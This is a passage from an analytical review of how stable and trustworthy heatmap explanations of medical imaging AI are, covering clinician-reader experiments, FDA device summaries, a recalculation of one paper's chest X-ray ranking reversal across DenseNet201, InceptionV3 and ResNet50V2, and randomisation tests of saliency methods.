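A hospital that saw only the Grad-CAM++ average of 0.643 wouldn't know that the maps for COVID-19 overlapped by 0.404. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight so that common ones wouldn't dominate. As a result, tuberculosis accounted for 4.2% of the test images but 52.8% of the average. Without tuberculosis, the average would fall to about 0.59. No choice of weights would reveal the COVID-19 result, so the developer has to report each disease separately.

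All of these problems can arise without any intent to deceive, but developers can also deliberately shape explanations to look reassuring.

### Do heatmaps lead clinicians astray?

False assurance matters most if a convincing map makes clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether this happens by having clinicians read images with AI advice, with and without explanations. The experiments below didn't vary the stability of the maps or give clinicians a stability score, so they test only one step of the sceptics' argument.

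Hatherley and colleagues rely on an experiment with a positive result. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. All of them saw the AI's score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 48 factory workers at Siemens, who checked circuit boards for defects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a lesion or defect and the accuracy on images without one:

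| Average result (%) | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they judged about 77% of the healthy images correctly with heatmaps and 68% without.

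Senoner and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues quote this account in their defence of medical explanations. But only the factory workers overruled more wrong predictions with heatmaps. The radiologists overruled fewer, as the sceptics would expect, though this difference might be due to chance, because the AI's error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images.

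Senoner and colleagues also made heatmaps for the X-rays with two other algorithms and found that the heatmaps looked similar. So these maps passed a simple cross-method check, but the radiologists who saw them still accepted about half of the AI's mistakes.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined more closely when maps mislead. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays, though most weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct.

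Over all the images, the four conditions didn't differ significantly, but the average combined two opposite effects. When a good map accompanied wrong advice, or a poor map accompanied right advice, participants were 4.9% less accurate than with no explanation. Poor maps could also help participants notice that the advice was wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with maps.

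The radiologists' ratings are close to what I have called plausibility, so the risky case is a map that highlights the tissue an expert would highlight even though the diagnosis is wrong. Such maps may well be stable, so a stability test can't screen them out.

Explanations that point to a region also seem to make people check less. In one experiment, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the important area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. The boxes led them to accept the advice more readily whether or not it was correct. However, specialists had drawn the boxes by hand, and no group saw the advice without an explanation.

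Other results are mixed:

- **No benefit:** Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues in which maps of suspected lung nodules didn't improve performance.
- **Benefit for less experienced doctors:** *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most, and experienced experts gained nothing significant.
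- **A small average benefit:** in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of these, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.
- **A large benefit from a weak design:** in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy with Grad-CAM. They always read each scan without the map first, so part of the gain could come from seeing it twice.
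- **Trust in wrong advice:** Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation types they tested. Without a comparison to unexplained advice, this can't show that the explanations caused the trust.

Clinicians are often unimpressed by the maps themselves. The radiographers in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained of vague or misplaced highlights. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), Khan, Adams and colleagues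 showed 47 neurosurgeons mock-ups of five kinds of explanation. Saliency maps got the lowest satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, and maps of the model's certainty got the highest, 4.18.

This distrust offers less protection than it seems to. In research Ghassemi presented in 2020, experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions just as much. So a doctor who calls a heatmap useless may still follow the diagnosis next to it.

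### Has this misled a regulator?

Attribution maps may be less common in approved devices than the debate suggests. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) reviewed FDA's public summaries for AI devices that help interpret medical images and found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products. Triage devices made up 59% of these products. They flag urgent scans so that doctors read them sooner, but they don't mark the location of a finding.

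More products gave no explanation than gave any one kind. Most of those that gave one showed a location. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases. McNamara and colleagues counted boxes and heatmaps together, so we don't know how many products displayed attribution maps. A box around a suspected tumour is often the device's main output, not an explanation of it. Since triage devices don't show locations, at most about 43 of the 104 products could have displayed attribution maps.

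Public summaries often lack more basic evidence too. Of the 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023, 323 had summaries that didn't mention a study design. Only 166 summaries gave the device's sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease that it detects. Six reported a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients. These figures support the sceptics' complaint that regulators ask for too few trials, but the tested performance that the sceptics would rely on is also often missing from the public record. Manufacturers may have given FDA more evidence in confidence.

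The standard of evidence in research papers is also low. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in three papers on explainable AI relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. They conclude that the risk of selective reporting "is not hypothetical", but the review's figure shows only that such reporting would be easy. A paper whose only evidence is a few attractive heatmaps has no stability scores to report selectively. The brain imaging review, in which most studies didn't evaluate robustness, also suggests that stability evidence is more often missing than misleading.

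None of these authors identifies an approval based on a misleading stability claim. Elangovan and Ting's example of a device that switches methods after clearance is hypothetical, and their InceptionV3 scores come from a research experiment. The risk to regulators is therefore an inference from how much the scores can vary, how little developers publish and how clinicians respond to heatmaps. Checking whether such an approval has already happened would probably require access to the confidential submissions, because the public summaries rarely document explainability.

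## Whether the chest X-ray ranking reversal holds up

The InceptionV3 scores and the ranking reversal behind the position paper's argument both come from one experiment. Elangovan and Ting took three networks pretrained on ImageNet (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They used 11,733 images for training and 3,354 for testing.

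An epoch is one pass through the training images. For the first ten epochs, the convolutional layers stayed frozen and only the final layer learned. For the next ten, the researchers trained the convolutional layers too, at a tenth of the learning rate. They then compared each network's maps at epoch 8 with its maps at epoch 19, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ at one late layer. They scored only the 2,430 images that all three networks labelled correctly at both epochs, so no map could change merely because the diagnosis did. These are the average IoU scores between the two epochs:

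| Method | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranks first under Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this a "complete architectural reversal", but ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods, so only the top two models change places.

Elangovan and Ting suggest that the pattern comes from how each network connects its layers. In DenseNet201, each layer receives the output of all the earlier ones, so the network may reuse and gradually refine the same features. InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes in parallel, and fine-tuning may change these pathways semi-independently. ResNet50V2 has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, which may let fine-tuning move features around more freely. Elangovan and Ting call these ideas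 "hypothesis-generating", and the experiment can't test them because it includes only one network of each kind and the three also differ in depth and size.

Another problem with the explanation for InceptionV3 is that it relies on Grad-CAM++ capturing interactions between the parallel pathways. In the Grad-CAM++ formula, each feature map's weight depends only on that map's own activations and gradients, so the formula does not compare one pathway with another.

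### One disease decides the LayerCAM ranking

The averages in the table give the five classes very unequal weights. Elangovan and Ting first average the IoU within each class $c$, then weight the class averages by how rare the class is:

$$\bar{S} = \sum_c w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} \text{IoU}_i, \qquad w_c \propto \frac{1}{\text{frequency of } c}$$

Averaging within each class already corrects for class size, so equal weights would give each class 20% of the total. The rarity weights correct for size again, so tuberculosis makes up more than half of the total. Lung opacity makes up 6%, although it has 36% of the images. At these class sizes, one tuberculosis image counts as much as about 73 lung opacity images.

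The scores for each class look quite different from the average. (The recalculations from here on use only published figures, but their results aren't in the paper.)

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 / InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 / InceptionV3 | More stable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23.5% | 0.833 / 0.806 | 0.816 / 0.622 | DenseNet201 under both |
| Pneumonia | 8.7% | 0.711 / 0.774 | 0.677 / 0.606 | Reverses |
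| Tuberculosis | 52.8% | 0.617 / 0.775 | 0.615 / 0.688 | InceptionV3 under both |
| COVID-19 | 8.9% | 0.825 / 0.720 | 0.818 / 0.404 | DenseNet201 under both |
| Lung opacity | 6.2% | 0.695 / 0.767 | 0.691 / 0.725 | InceptionV3 under both |

The ranking reverses in only one class, pneumonia. In the other four, the same network leads under both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. The average ranking reverses mainly because the leads change in size. DenseNet201's lead for COVID-19 grows from 0.105 to 0.414, while InceptionV3's lead for tuberculosis falls by more than half.

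Tuberculosis alone contributes 0.083 to InceptionV3's LayerCAM lead of 0.078, which means the other classes together slightly favour DenseNet201. Other ways of averaging give these results:

| Averaging | InceptionV3's lead, LayerCAM | DenseNet201's lead, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's weights | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Every class counts equally | 0.032 | 0.114 |
| Every image counts equally | 0.019 | 0.127 |
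| The paper's weights, without tuberculosis | −0.012 | 0.183 |

The figures in the third row come from the paper's own significance tests. The LayerCAM lead has an effect size of 0.10 (the average difference divided by its standard deviation), which is negligible on the paper's scale. Elangovan and Ting seem to accept this in their conclusion, where they describe the two networks as roughly equal under LayerCAM. That leaves a near tie under LayerCAM and a clear lead under the other method. Without tuberculosis, which has at most 141 images, DenseNet201 leads under both methods and there is no reversal.

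### How much comes from the network

The six averages can also show how much of the variation belongs to the network, to the method and to the interaction between them, using the additive model from earlier. Each share below is that part's sum of squares divided by the total:

| Averages | Architecture | Method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, the paper's weights | 82% | 13% | 5% |
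| Three networks, every image equal | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Without ResNet50V2, the paper's weights | 3% | 55% | 42% |
| Without ResNet50V2, every image equal | 18% | 48% | 33% |

When all three networks are compared, the results favour the view that the model matters most. ResNet50V2's maps overlap far less than the others' under either method, so testing with a second method would have added little. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stability is not an intrinsic model trait.

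When only DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 are compared, however, the architecture accounts for little of the variation, and its interaction with the attribution method accounts for a third or more, as the pair view predicts. So the same experiment supports the position paper or its main rival depending on whether the weakest network is included. As with the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, these shares depend on which networks and methods were tested. They also have no error bars, and the interaction share includes any chance differences in how a particular network trained.

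### The proposed score

For their proposed benchmark score, Elangovan and Ting take a model's average stability $\bar{S}_m$ and subtract a penalty for its variance across methods, $V_m$. With $n$ methods, and $S_{ma}$ again standing for the stability of model $m$ under method $a$:

$$V_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\big(S_{ma} - \bar{S}_m\big)^2, \qquad \text{Score}_m = \alpha\,\bar{S}_m - \beta\,V_m$$

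They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 and publish scores of 0.736 for DenseNet201, 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.468 for ResNet50V2. But the weighted averages in their main results are 0.694 for DenseNet201 and 0.705 for InceptionV3, which puts InceptionV3 first. The published scores match the averages in which every image counts equally.

The penalty doesn't decide the winner in either version. With two methods, the variance is the square of half the difference between their scores, and for InceptionV3 this variance is only 0.0045. InceptionV3's weighted average is 0.0155 higher than DenseNet201's, so $\beta$ would have to be about 3.4 times $\alpha$ for DenseNet201 to win. When every image counts equally, DenseNet201 has the higher average before any penalty. A benchmark that used this score would mostly rank networks by average IoU.

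Subtracting each method's average first leaves only the interaction and reverses the result. DenseNet201 now has the highest variance, 0.0018, against 0.0004 for InceptionV3 and 0.0005 for ResNet50V2. It stands out because it loses almost nothing under Grad-CAM++, while the other two networks each lose about 0.135. The original variance is more useful to a manufacturer who may switch methods later, since any drop matters, while the adjusted variance is more useful to a researcher asking whether the ranking depends on the method.

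The advice to prefer DenseNet201 also assumes that the networks diagnose equally well. All three have AUCs of at least 0.995, but DenseNet201 labelled 93.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for each of the other two, so it made more than twice as many mistakes as either of them.

### Other measures, other rankings

IoU is the paper's primary measure, but it isn't the only one. Elangovan and Ting also measured how far the centre of the highlight moved, as a share of the image's diagonal, and the Pearson correlation between the two maps. The table ranks the networks from most to least stable:

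| Measure | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | InceptionV3 0.777, DenseNet201 0.699, ResNet50V2 0.519 | DenseNet201 0.690, InceptionV3 0.643, ResNet50V2 0.383 |
| Movement of the centre | InceptionV3 0.090, DenseNet201 0.096, ResNet50V2 0.101 | DenseNet201 0.100, InceptionV3 0.136, ResNet50V2 0.138 |
| Correlation | ResNet50V2 0.403, DenseNet201 0.368, InceptionV3 0.220 | ResNet50V2 0.506, InceptionV3 0.386, DenseNet201 0.345 |

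When stability is measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 has the *most* stable maps under both methods. DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 still swap places between methods, but in the opposite direction. The swap supports the claim that rankings can depend on the method, but the correlation results remove much of the reason to recommend DenseNet201.

Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest IoU but the lowest correlation. This looks suspicious because very large highlights would produce the same pattern. Two highlights that each cover 87% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.777, even if their positions are unrelated. The paper doesn't report the highlighted area, but the threshold of 0.2 is low enough for it to be large. The standard InceptionV3 also has a coarser grid at the layer in question, with five by five cells for a 224-pixel image, compared with seven by seven in the other two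 networks.

IoU also falls when a highlight changes size without moving. The paper's fourth measure subtracts the entropy of the later map from that of the earlier one, so a negative value means that the map spread out. ResNet50V2 scored −0.516 under Grad-CAM++, which Elangovan and Ting describe as "extreme concentration", although their formula implies the opposite. An evenly filled highlight that spread this much would become 1.4 times as large, so even if it contained all of the old highlight, the IoU could not exceed 0.70.

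The choice of threshold alone can change a ranking. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the main highlight in each heatmap and counted it as a success if its IoU with a radiologist's box was at least 0.1. With the highlight threshold at half the map's range, Grad-CAM succeeded on 56.9% of 984 boxes and its forerunner, class activation mapping, on 52.7%. With the same networks, images and maps, but thresholds of 0.6 for Grad-CAM and 0.7 for class activation mapping, the order reversed, to 58.1% and 58.8%. The original threshold had put class activation mapping at a disadvantage because its typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, compared with 2.8 times for Grad-CAM.

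### Two methods that should have agreed

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are closely related and differ mainly in whether they average the positive gradients first. Elangovan and Ting describe Grad-CAM++ as using higher-order gradients, but Lerma and Lucas point out that the formula in common use needs only first derivatives. Which gradients the software keeps matters more in practice. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the negative gradients in Grad-CAM++, it did worse than plain Grad-CAM.

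For InceptionV3, the two methods should have given almost the same maps. Elangovan and Ting applied them to a layer called mixed10, the last block of the network. In the standard design, the network averages each of this block's 2,048 feature maps and passes the averages straight to one linear layer. That is the case described earlier, in which the gradient is the same at every position. If $w_k$ is the linear layer's weight for feature map $k$ and $\bar{A}^k$ is that map's average activation, then, up to a constant that the rescaling removes,

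$$L_{\text{LayerCAM}} \propto \sum_k \text{ReLU}(w_k)\,A^k, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM++}} \propto \sum_k \frac{\text{ReLU}(w_k)}{2 + w_k \bar{A}^k}\,A^k$$

The term $w_k \bar{A}^k$ is the feature map's contribution to the class score. With 2,048 maps contributing to the score, most contributions should be much smaller than 2, so the two formulas should be almost proportional. For example, a contribution of 0.1 would change a map's relative weight by about 5%.

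The paper reports the opposite. InceptionV3's average IoU differs by 0.134 between the methods, and for one COVID-19 X-ray the IoU drops from 0.949 under LayerCAM to 0.071 under Grad-CAM++. Exploding weights can't explain these differences. Lerma and Lucas found values of $\alpha$ as extreme as −1.4 million in another network, but such values occur when the denominator is close to zero. The activations in InceptionV3's mixed10 layer are never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient is positive.

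That leaves two likely explanations. The network may have had extra layers after mixed10, although Elangovan and Ting describe the part they trained first as just the "final dense layer". Or the code may have departed from the published formulas, for instance by keeping negative gradients in one method and dropping them in the other. In that case, the reversal would come from a software setting, not from InceptionV3's parallel pathways. It would still be a good reason to make developers record every setting.

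In the standard DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2, a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the chosen layer and the averaging, so the gradient can be zero at some positions and the two methods' maps can differ more. DenseNet201's near-identical scores could therefore mean that dense connections make its maps robust, as the paper suggests, or just that both methods produced nearly the same maps. Comparing the two methods' maps for the same image at the same epoch would show which, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

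The choice of layer also left LayerCAM's main distinguishing feature largely untested. Jiang and colleagues designed it to produce maps at different depths of a network, because maps from the final layer are coarse. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two gradient-based methods, and suggest testing others, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

### One training run per network

The paper reports $p < 0.001$ for every comparison, including the LayerCAM gap of 0.019. These tests treat the 2,430 images as the sample, so they are good evidence that the same three trained networks would give similar results on similar X-rays. They don't show whether retrained networks would do the same, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

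Retraining a classifier can change the conclusion of a heatmap comparison. Qiu trained a smaller DenseNet on chest X-rays three times and compared its Grad-CAM maps with maps from a separate, fixed network that was not trained on disease labels. In one run, the two located disease about equally well ($p = 0.855$). In the other two, Grad-CAM was significantly better ($p = 0.0039$ and $0.024$). The difference must have come from the retrained classifier, because the other network's maps were the same each time.

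InceptionV3's LayerCAM lead is the part of the reversal that most needs repeat runs, because the gap is only 0.019. If the average IoU of each network in the position paper varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, it would take about nine runs of each network for that gap to reach two standard errors. The Grad-CAM++ gap of 0.127 would exceed two standard errors with a single run of each.

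*When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) also reports that rankings can reverse between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. But this companion paper uses the same three architectures and the same two-stage training on a five-class chest X-ray task, so it is not an independent replication. Its abstract describes stability as an interaction between architecture, *training phase* and method, a more cautious conclusion than the one in the position paper's title.

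Several figures in the position paper also disagree:

- The effect size for InceptionV3's drop between methods is 1.47 in the text and 0.73 in the table that the text cites. On the paper's scale, the first is large and the second medium.
- The AUCs at epoch 8 range from 0.971 to 0.974 in the main text and from 0.969 to 0.995 in the appendix.
- A caption credits InceptionV3 with the highest LayerCAM IoU in four of five classes, but the table under it shows three.
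- The example heatmaps carry the labels epoch 9 and epoch 18, not 8 and 19.

These look like reporting errors. None of them changes the order of the networks, but they make it harder to be confident about small differences.

### Should the maps have stayed the same?

At epoch 8, only the final layer had learned from X-rays, and the convolutional layers still had their weights from training on everyday photographs. By epoch 19, the whole network had adapted to X-rays. If fine-tuning taught it to recognise lung disease, the evidence it used should have changed, and a faithful map would have changed too.

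The networks also improved by different amounts. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 for InceptionV3, from 0.911 to 0.959 for ResNet50V2 and from 0.935 to 0.941 for DenseNet201. They performed about equally well at the end of the comparison but not at the start. Keeping only correctly labelled images doesn't solve this, because a network can reach the right label for a bad reason at epoch 8 and a good one at epoch 19. InceptionV3 improved the most, so its IoU of 0.777 could mean that it kept relying on the same regions when it should have switched to better ones.

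DenseNet201 improved only slightly, and its AUC was already 0.995 at epoch 8. That is surprisingly high for features learned from photographs of animals and household objects. The classes may have been easy to separate for reasons unrelated to disease, such as differences between the hospitals that supplied the images. Elangovan and Ting don't say where the images came from, so readers can't check this.

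They argue that when the highlighted region changes for the same disease, the model's reasoning is inconsistent, and that developers should prefer networks whose explanations remain stable. This argument is more convincing for a routine update to a finished device than for the step from photograph features to X-ray features. Even after an update, though, a model can perform worse while its maps stay the same. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared maps before and after applying methods that adjust a trained model to new data while it is in use. One method, T3A, left the maps unchanged, with a stability score of 1.000, but reduced the model's AUC by 0.134. Another, BN-Adapt, lowered the stability score to 0.786 but reduced the AUC by only 0.016. Someone choosing between the two by map stability would have picked T3A, even though it reduced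 the AUC more.

The timing of a change in attributions may show whether it is healthy or worrying. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks which words a text classifier relies on across fine-tuning epochs. The attributions often settle before validation accuracy peaks, and the paper proposes that any later drift occurs because the model is shifting towards brittle shortcuts. By this reasoning, comparing epoch 18 with epoch 19 would tell a developer more than comparing epoch 8 with epoch 19, because the longer gap can't show whether the maps had settled.

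### What survives, and what would settle it

ResNet50V2 has the lowest IoU in all five classes under both methods, so that result doesn't depend on how the classes are weighted. The networks also differ consistently across classes in how sensitive they are to the method. DenseNet201's IoU never differs by more than 0.034 between the methods, while InceptionV3's differs by 0.042 to 0.316. Taken as published, these measurements are enough to support the weak claim that a stability score should be reported with the attribution method used. The ranking reversal requires both DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ and InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM. DenseNet201's lead holds under every way of averaging the IoU, but not when IoU is replaced with correlation. InceptionV3's lead is much less secure.

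A replication should start by checking that the two methods give different maps for the same network at the same epoch. If the maps are the same for InceptionV3, the original gap came from the implementation and there is no reversal to explain. The replication should also test earlier layers and at least one method that doesn't work by weighting feature maps, such as Integrated Gradients or LIME.

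Each network needs perhaps ten training runs. For studying how explanations vary with random variation in training, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend correlation for comparing many designs, partly because it allows simple confidence intervals. They recommend box plots for examining individual models. Researchers who also report IoU should keep a fixed share of each map, such as the top tenth, so that larger highlighted areas don't raise the score.

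They could also borrow a control from Qiu, who kept each model's box the same size and moved it elsewhere in the image. For class activation mapping, the best displaced box still got about three quarters of the original score. Here, they could move the epoch 19 highlight to other positions and measure how much of the IoU remains. InceptionV3's score of 0.777 would mean little if a displaced highlight scored 0.7.

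Finally, the researchers should decide on the class weights and the comparison between DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 before they see any results. Confirming the reversal would require the confidence interval for the gap between the two networks to lie entirely above zero under one method and entirely below zero under the other.

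## What other medical imaging studies found

The ranking reversal in the position paper comes from three networks, each trained once, so it would be more convincing if other teams had found it too. Detecting a reversal requires scoring at least two networks separately under at least two attribution methods, which several of the best-known studies of medical heatmaps didn't do. They compared methods and used a second network only to check whether its maps resembled the first one's.

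### Retrained and replaced networks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this research in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 on two public sets of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one of 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. They tested eight attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, XRAI, Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. They assessed each method on four criteria: localisation (how well its maps picked out the region that experts marked), sensitivity to random weights, repeatability between two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility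 between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

All eight methods failed at least one test. These are the SSIM scores for repeatability and reproducibility, with the scores of networks that Arun and colleagues trained specifically to locate the disease:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Most repeatable method | XRAI, 0.643 | XRAI, 0.836 |
| Least repeatable method | SmoothGrad, 0.176 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 |
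| Most reproducible method | XRAI, 0.487 | XRAI, 0.754 |
| Least reproducible method | Plain gradient, 0.169 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 |
| Two copies of a localisation network | U-Net, 0.976 | RetinaNet, 0.802 |

The U-Net's score is probably too high to be a fair benchmark. A pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the image, so two U-Net outputs are mostly blank, and shared blank areas raise SSIM. The passing mark of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, since Arun and colleagues chose it because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1.

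Arun and colleagues found that, on pneumonia images, every method's maps were more alike between two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 than between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. They were surprised that, on pneumothorax images, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients gave maps that were more alike between the two architectures than between the two copies. They compared only one pair of copies, so an unusual training run could explain the pneumothorax result.

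The choice of method made a large difference, and XRAI ranked first on both datasets. But Arun and colleagues measured repeatability only for InceptionV3, not DenseNet121, so their results don't show which network was more stable or whether the answer would change with the method.

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) ran the same four tests on arm and hand X-rays, using six of the eight methods. They measured overlap with IoU. Repeatability ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for Integrated Gradients, and reproducibility from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI. For comparison, three radiologists who drew boxes around fractures, implants and arthritis had an average IoU of 0.613.

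SmoothGrad was again the least repeatable method, but Integrated Gradients, which had failed the repeatability test on both of Arun and colleagues' datasets, was the most repeatable here. The body part and the similarity measure both changed, so it's unclear which of them led to its higher ranking.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) compared the repeatability of different architectures, which neither study above did. The team trained five copies each of VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. Each copy learned from a different selection of the training images. To compare two maps, they divided the image into six sectors of the optic disc plus the background, ranked these regions by their share of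 each map's brightest area, and correlated the two rankings.

Maps from two trained copies of VGG19 or InceptionV3 typically had a correlation between 0 and 0.25. Copies of ResNet50 and Xception agreed better, and Xception's maps changed least. Maps from different architectures had an average correlation of about 0.125. So the network affects repeatability, and Arun and colleagues may have measured it on one of the less repeatable networks. In the same study, maps from a trained network and one with random weights reached correlations of up to about 0.25, so two trained copies of VGG19 often agreed no better than a trained network and a random one.

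Sigut and colleagues warn against blaming the methods for this, because equally accurate networks may have learned to use different parts of the retina. They did not report whether the four architectures ranked in the same order under each method.

### Stability that comes from ignoring the model

XRAI's high repeatability looks less impressive because it failed a test with random weights on both datasets. Arun and colleagues replaced InceptionV3's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each method's new maps with the original ones. A method passed if the similarity fell below that of maps for different X-rays, estimated from 50 random pairs. Even when the whole network was randomised, XRAI's maps resembled the originals more than maps for different X-rays resembled each other.

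This is probably because XRAI divides the image into regions before ranking them. The regions follow edges in the X-ray, so two networks' maps share many of the same borders whatever the networks have learned. Some of XRAI's stability therefore comes from the image. The image can't be the only influence on the maps, though, because they also located disease better with the trained network than with the random one.

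An earlier conference version of the arm and hand study, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, also reported which methods passed the random-weight test. Comparing all four sets of results shows how little the verdicts agree:

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Arms and hands, conference version | Arms and hands, 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
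| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No method got the same verdict every time. Four of the six verdicts changed between the two versions of the arm and hand study, even though both used the same collection of X-rays and the same methods. Details such as the threshold for passing may affect the verdict as much as the choice of method does. A regulator who read that Grad-CAM had "passed the randomisation test" would need to know which version it passed.

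Randomising the labels also changes which methods pass. All nine methods that Sigut and colleagues tested passed when the weights were randomised. Sigut and colleagues then retrained the networks after changing the labels of half the training images. For some architectures, Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by its effect on the model's score when used to mask the image, still produced maps rather similar to the originals, so Sigut and colleagues dropped both methods. Guided Backpropagation had passed Arun and colleagues' weight randomisation test on both datasets.

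A more direct approach is to check whether the map changes when the prediction does. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this called prediction–saliency correlation. They made subtle changes to images and compared how the model's output and its map changed. The painted lung-shaped ovals would fail this test because they don't change with the prediction.

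Zhang and colleagues tested seven common methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans, and the methods did badly on this measure. On the X-rays, the best score for sensitivity (whether the map changes when the prediction changes) was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). The best score for robustness (whether the map stays the same when the prediction stays the same) was 0.12 (0.0 to 0.25). If read as ordinary correlations, these scores would account for about 6% and 1% of the variation.

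The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internal details. Their changes to the X-rays lowered its AUC by 8.6% but did not affect its maps. A developer who measured only how much the maps changed would have judged them very stable. A doctor would probably not notice the changes to the images, since two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays correctly identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time.

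### Agreement with experts' markings

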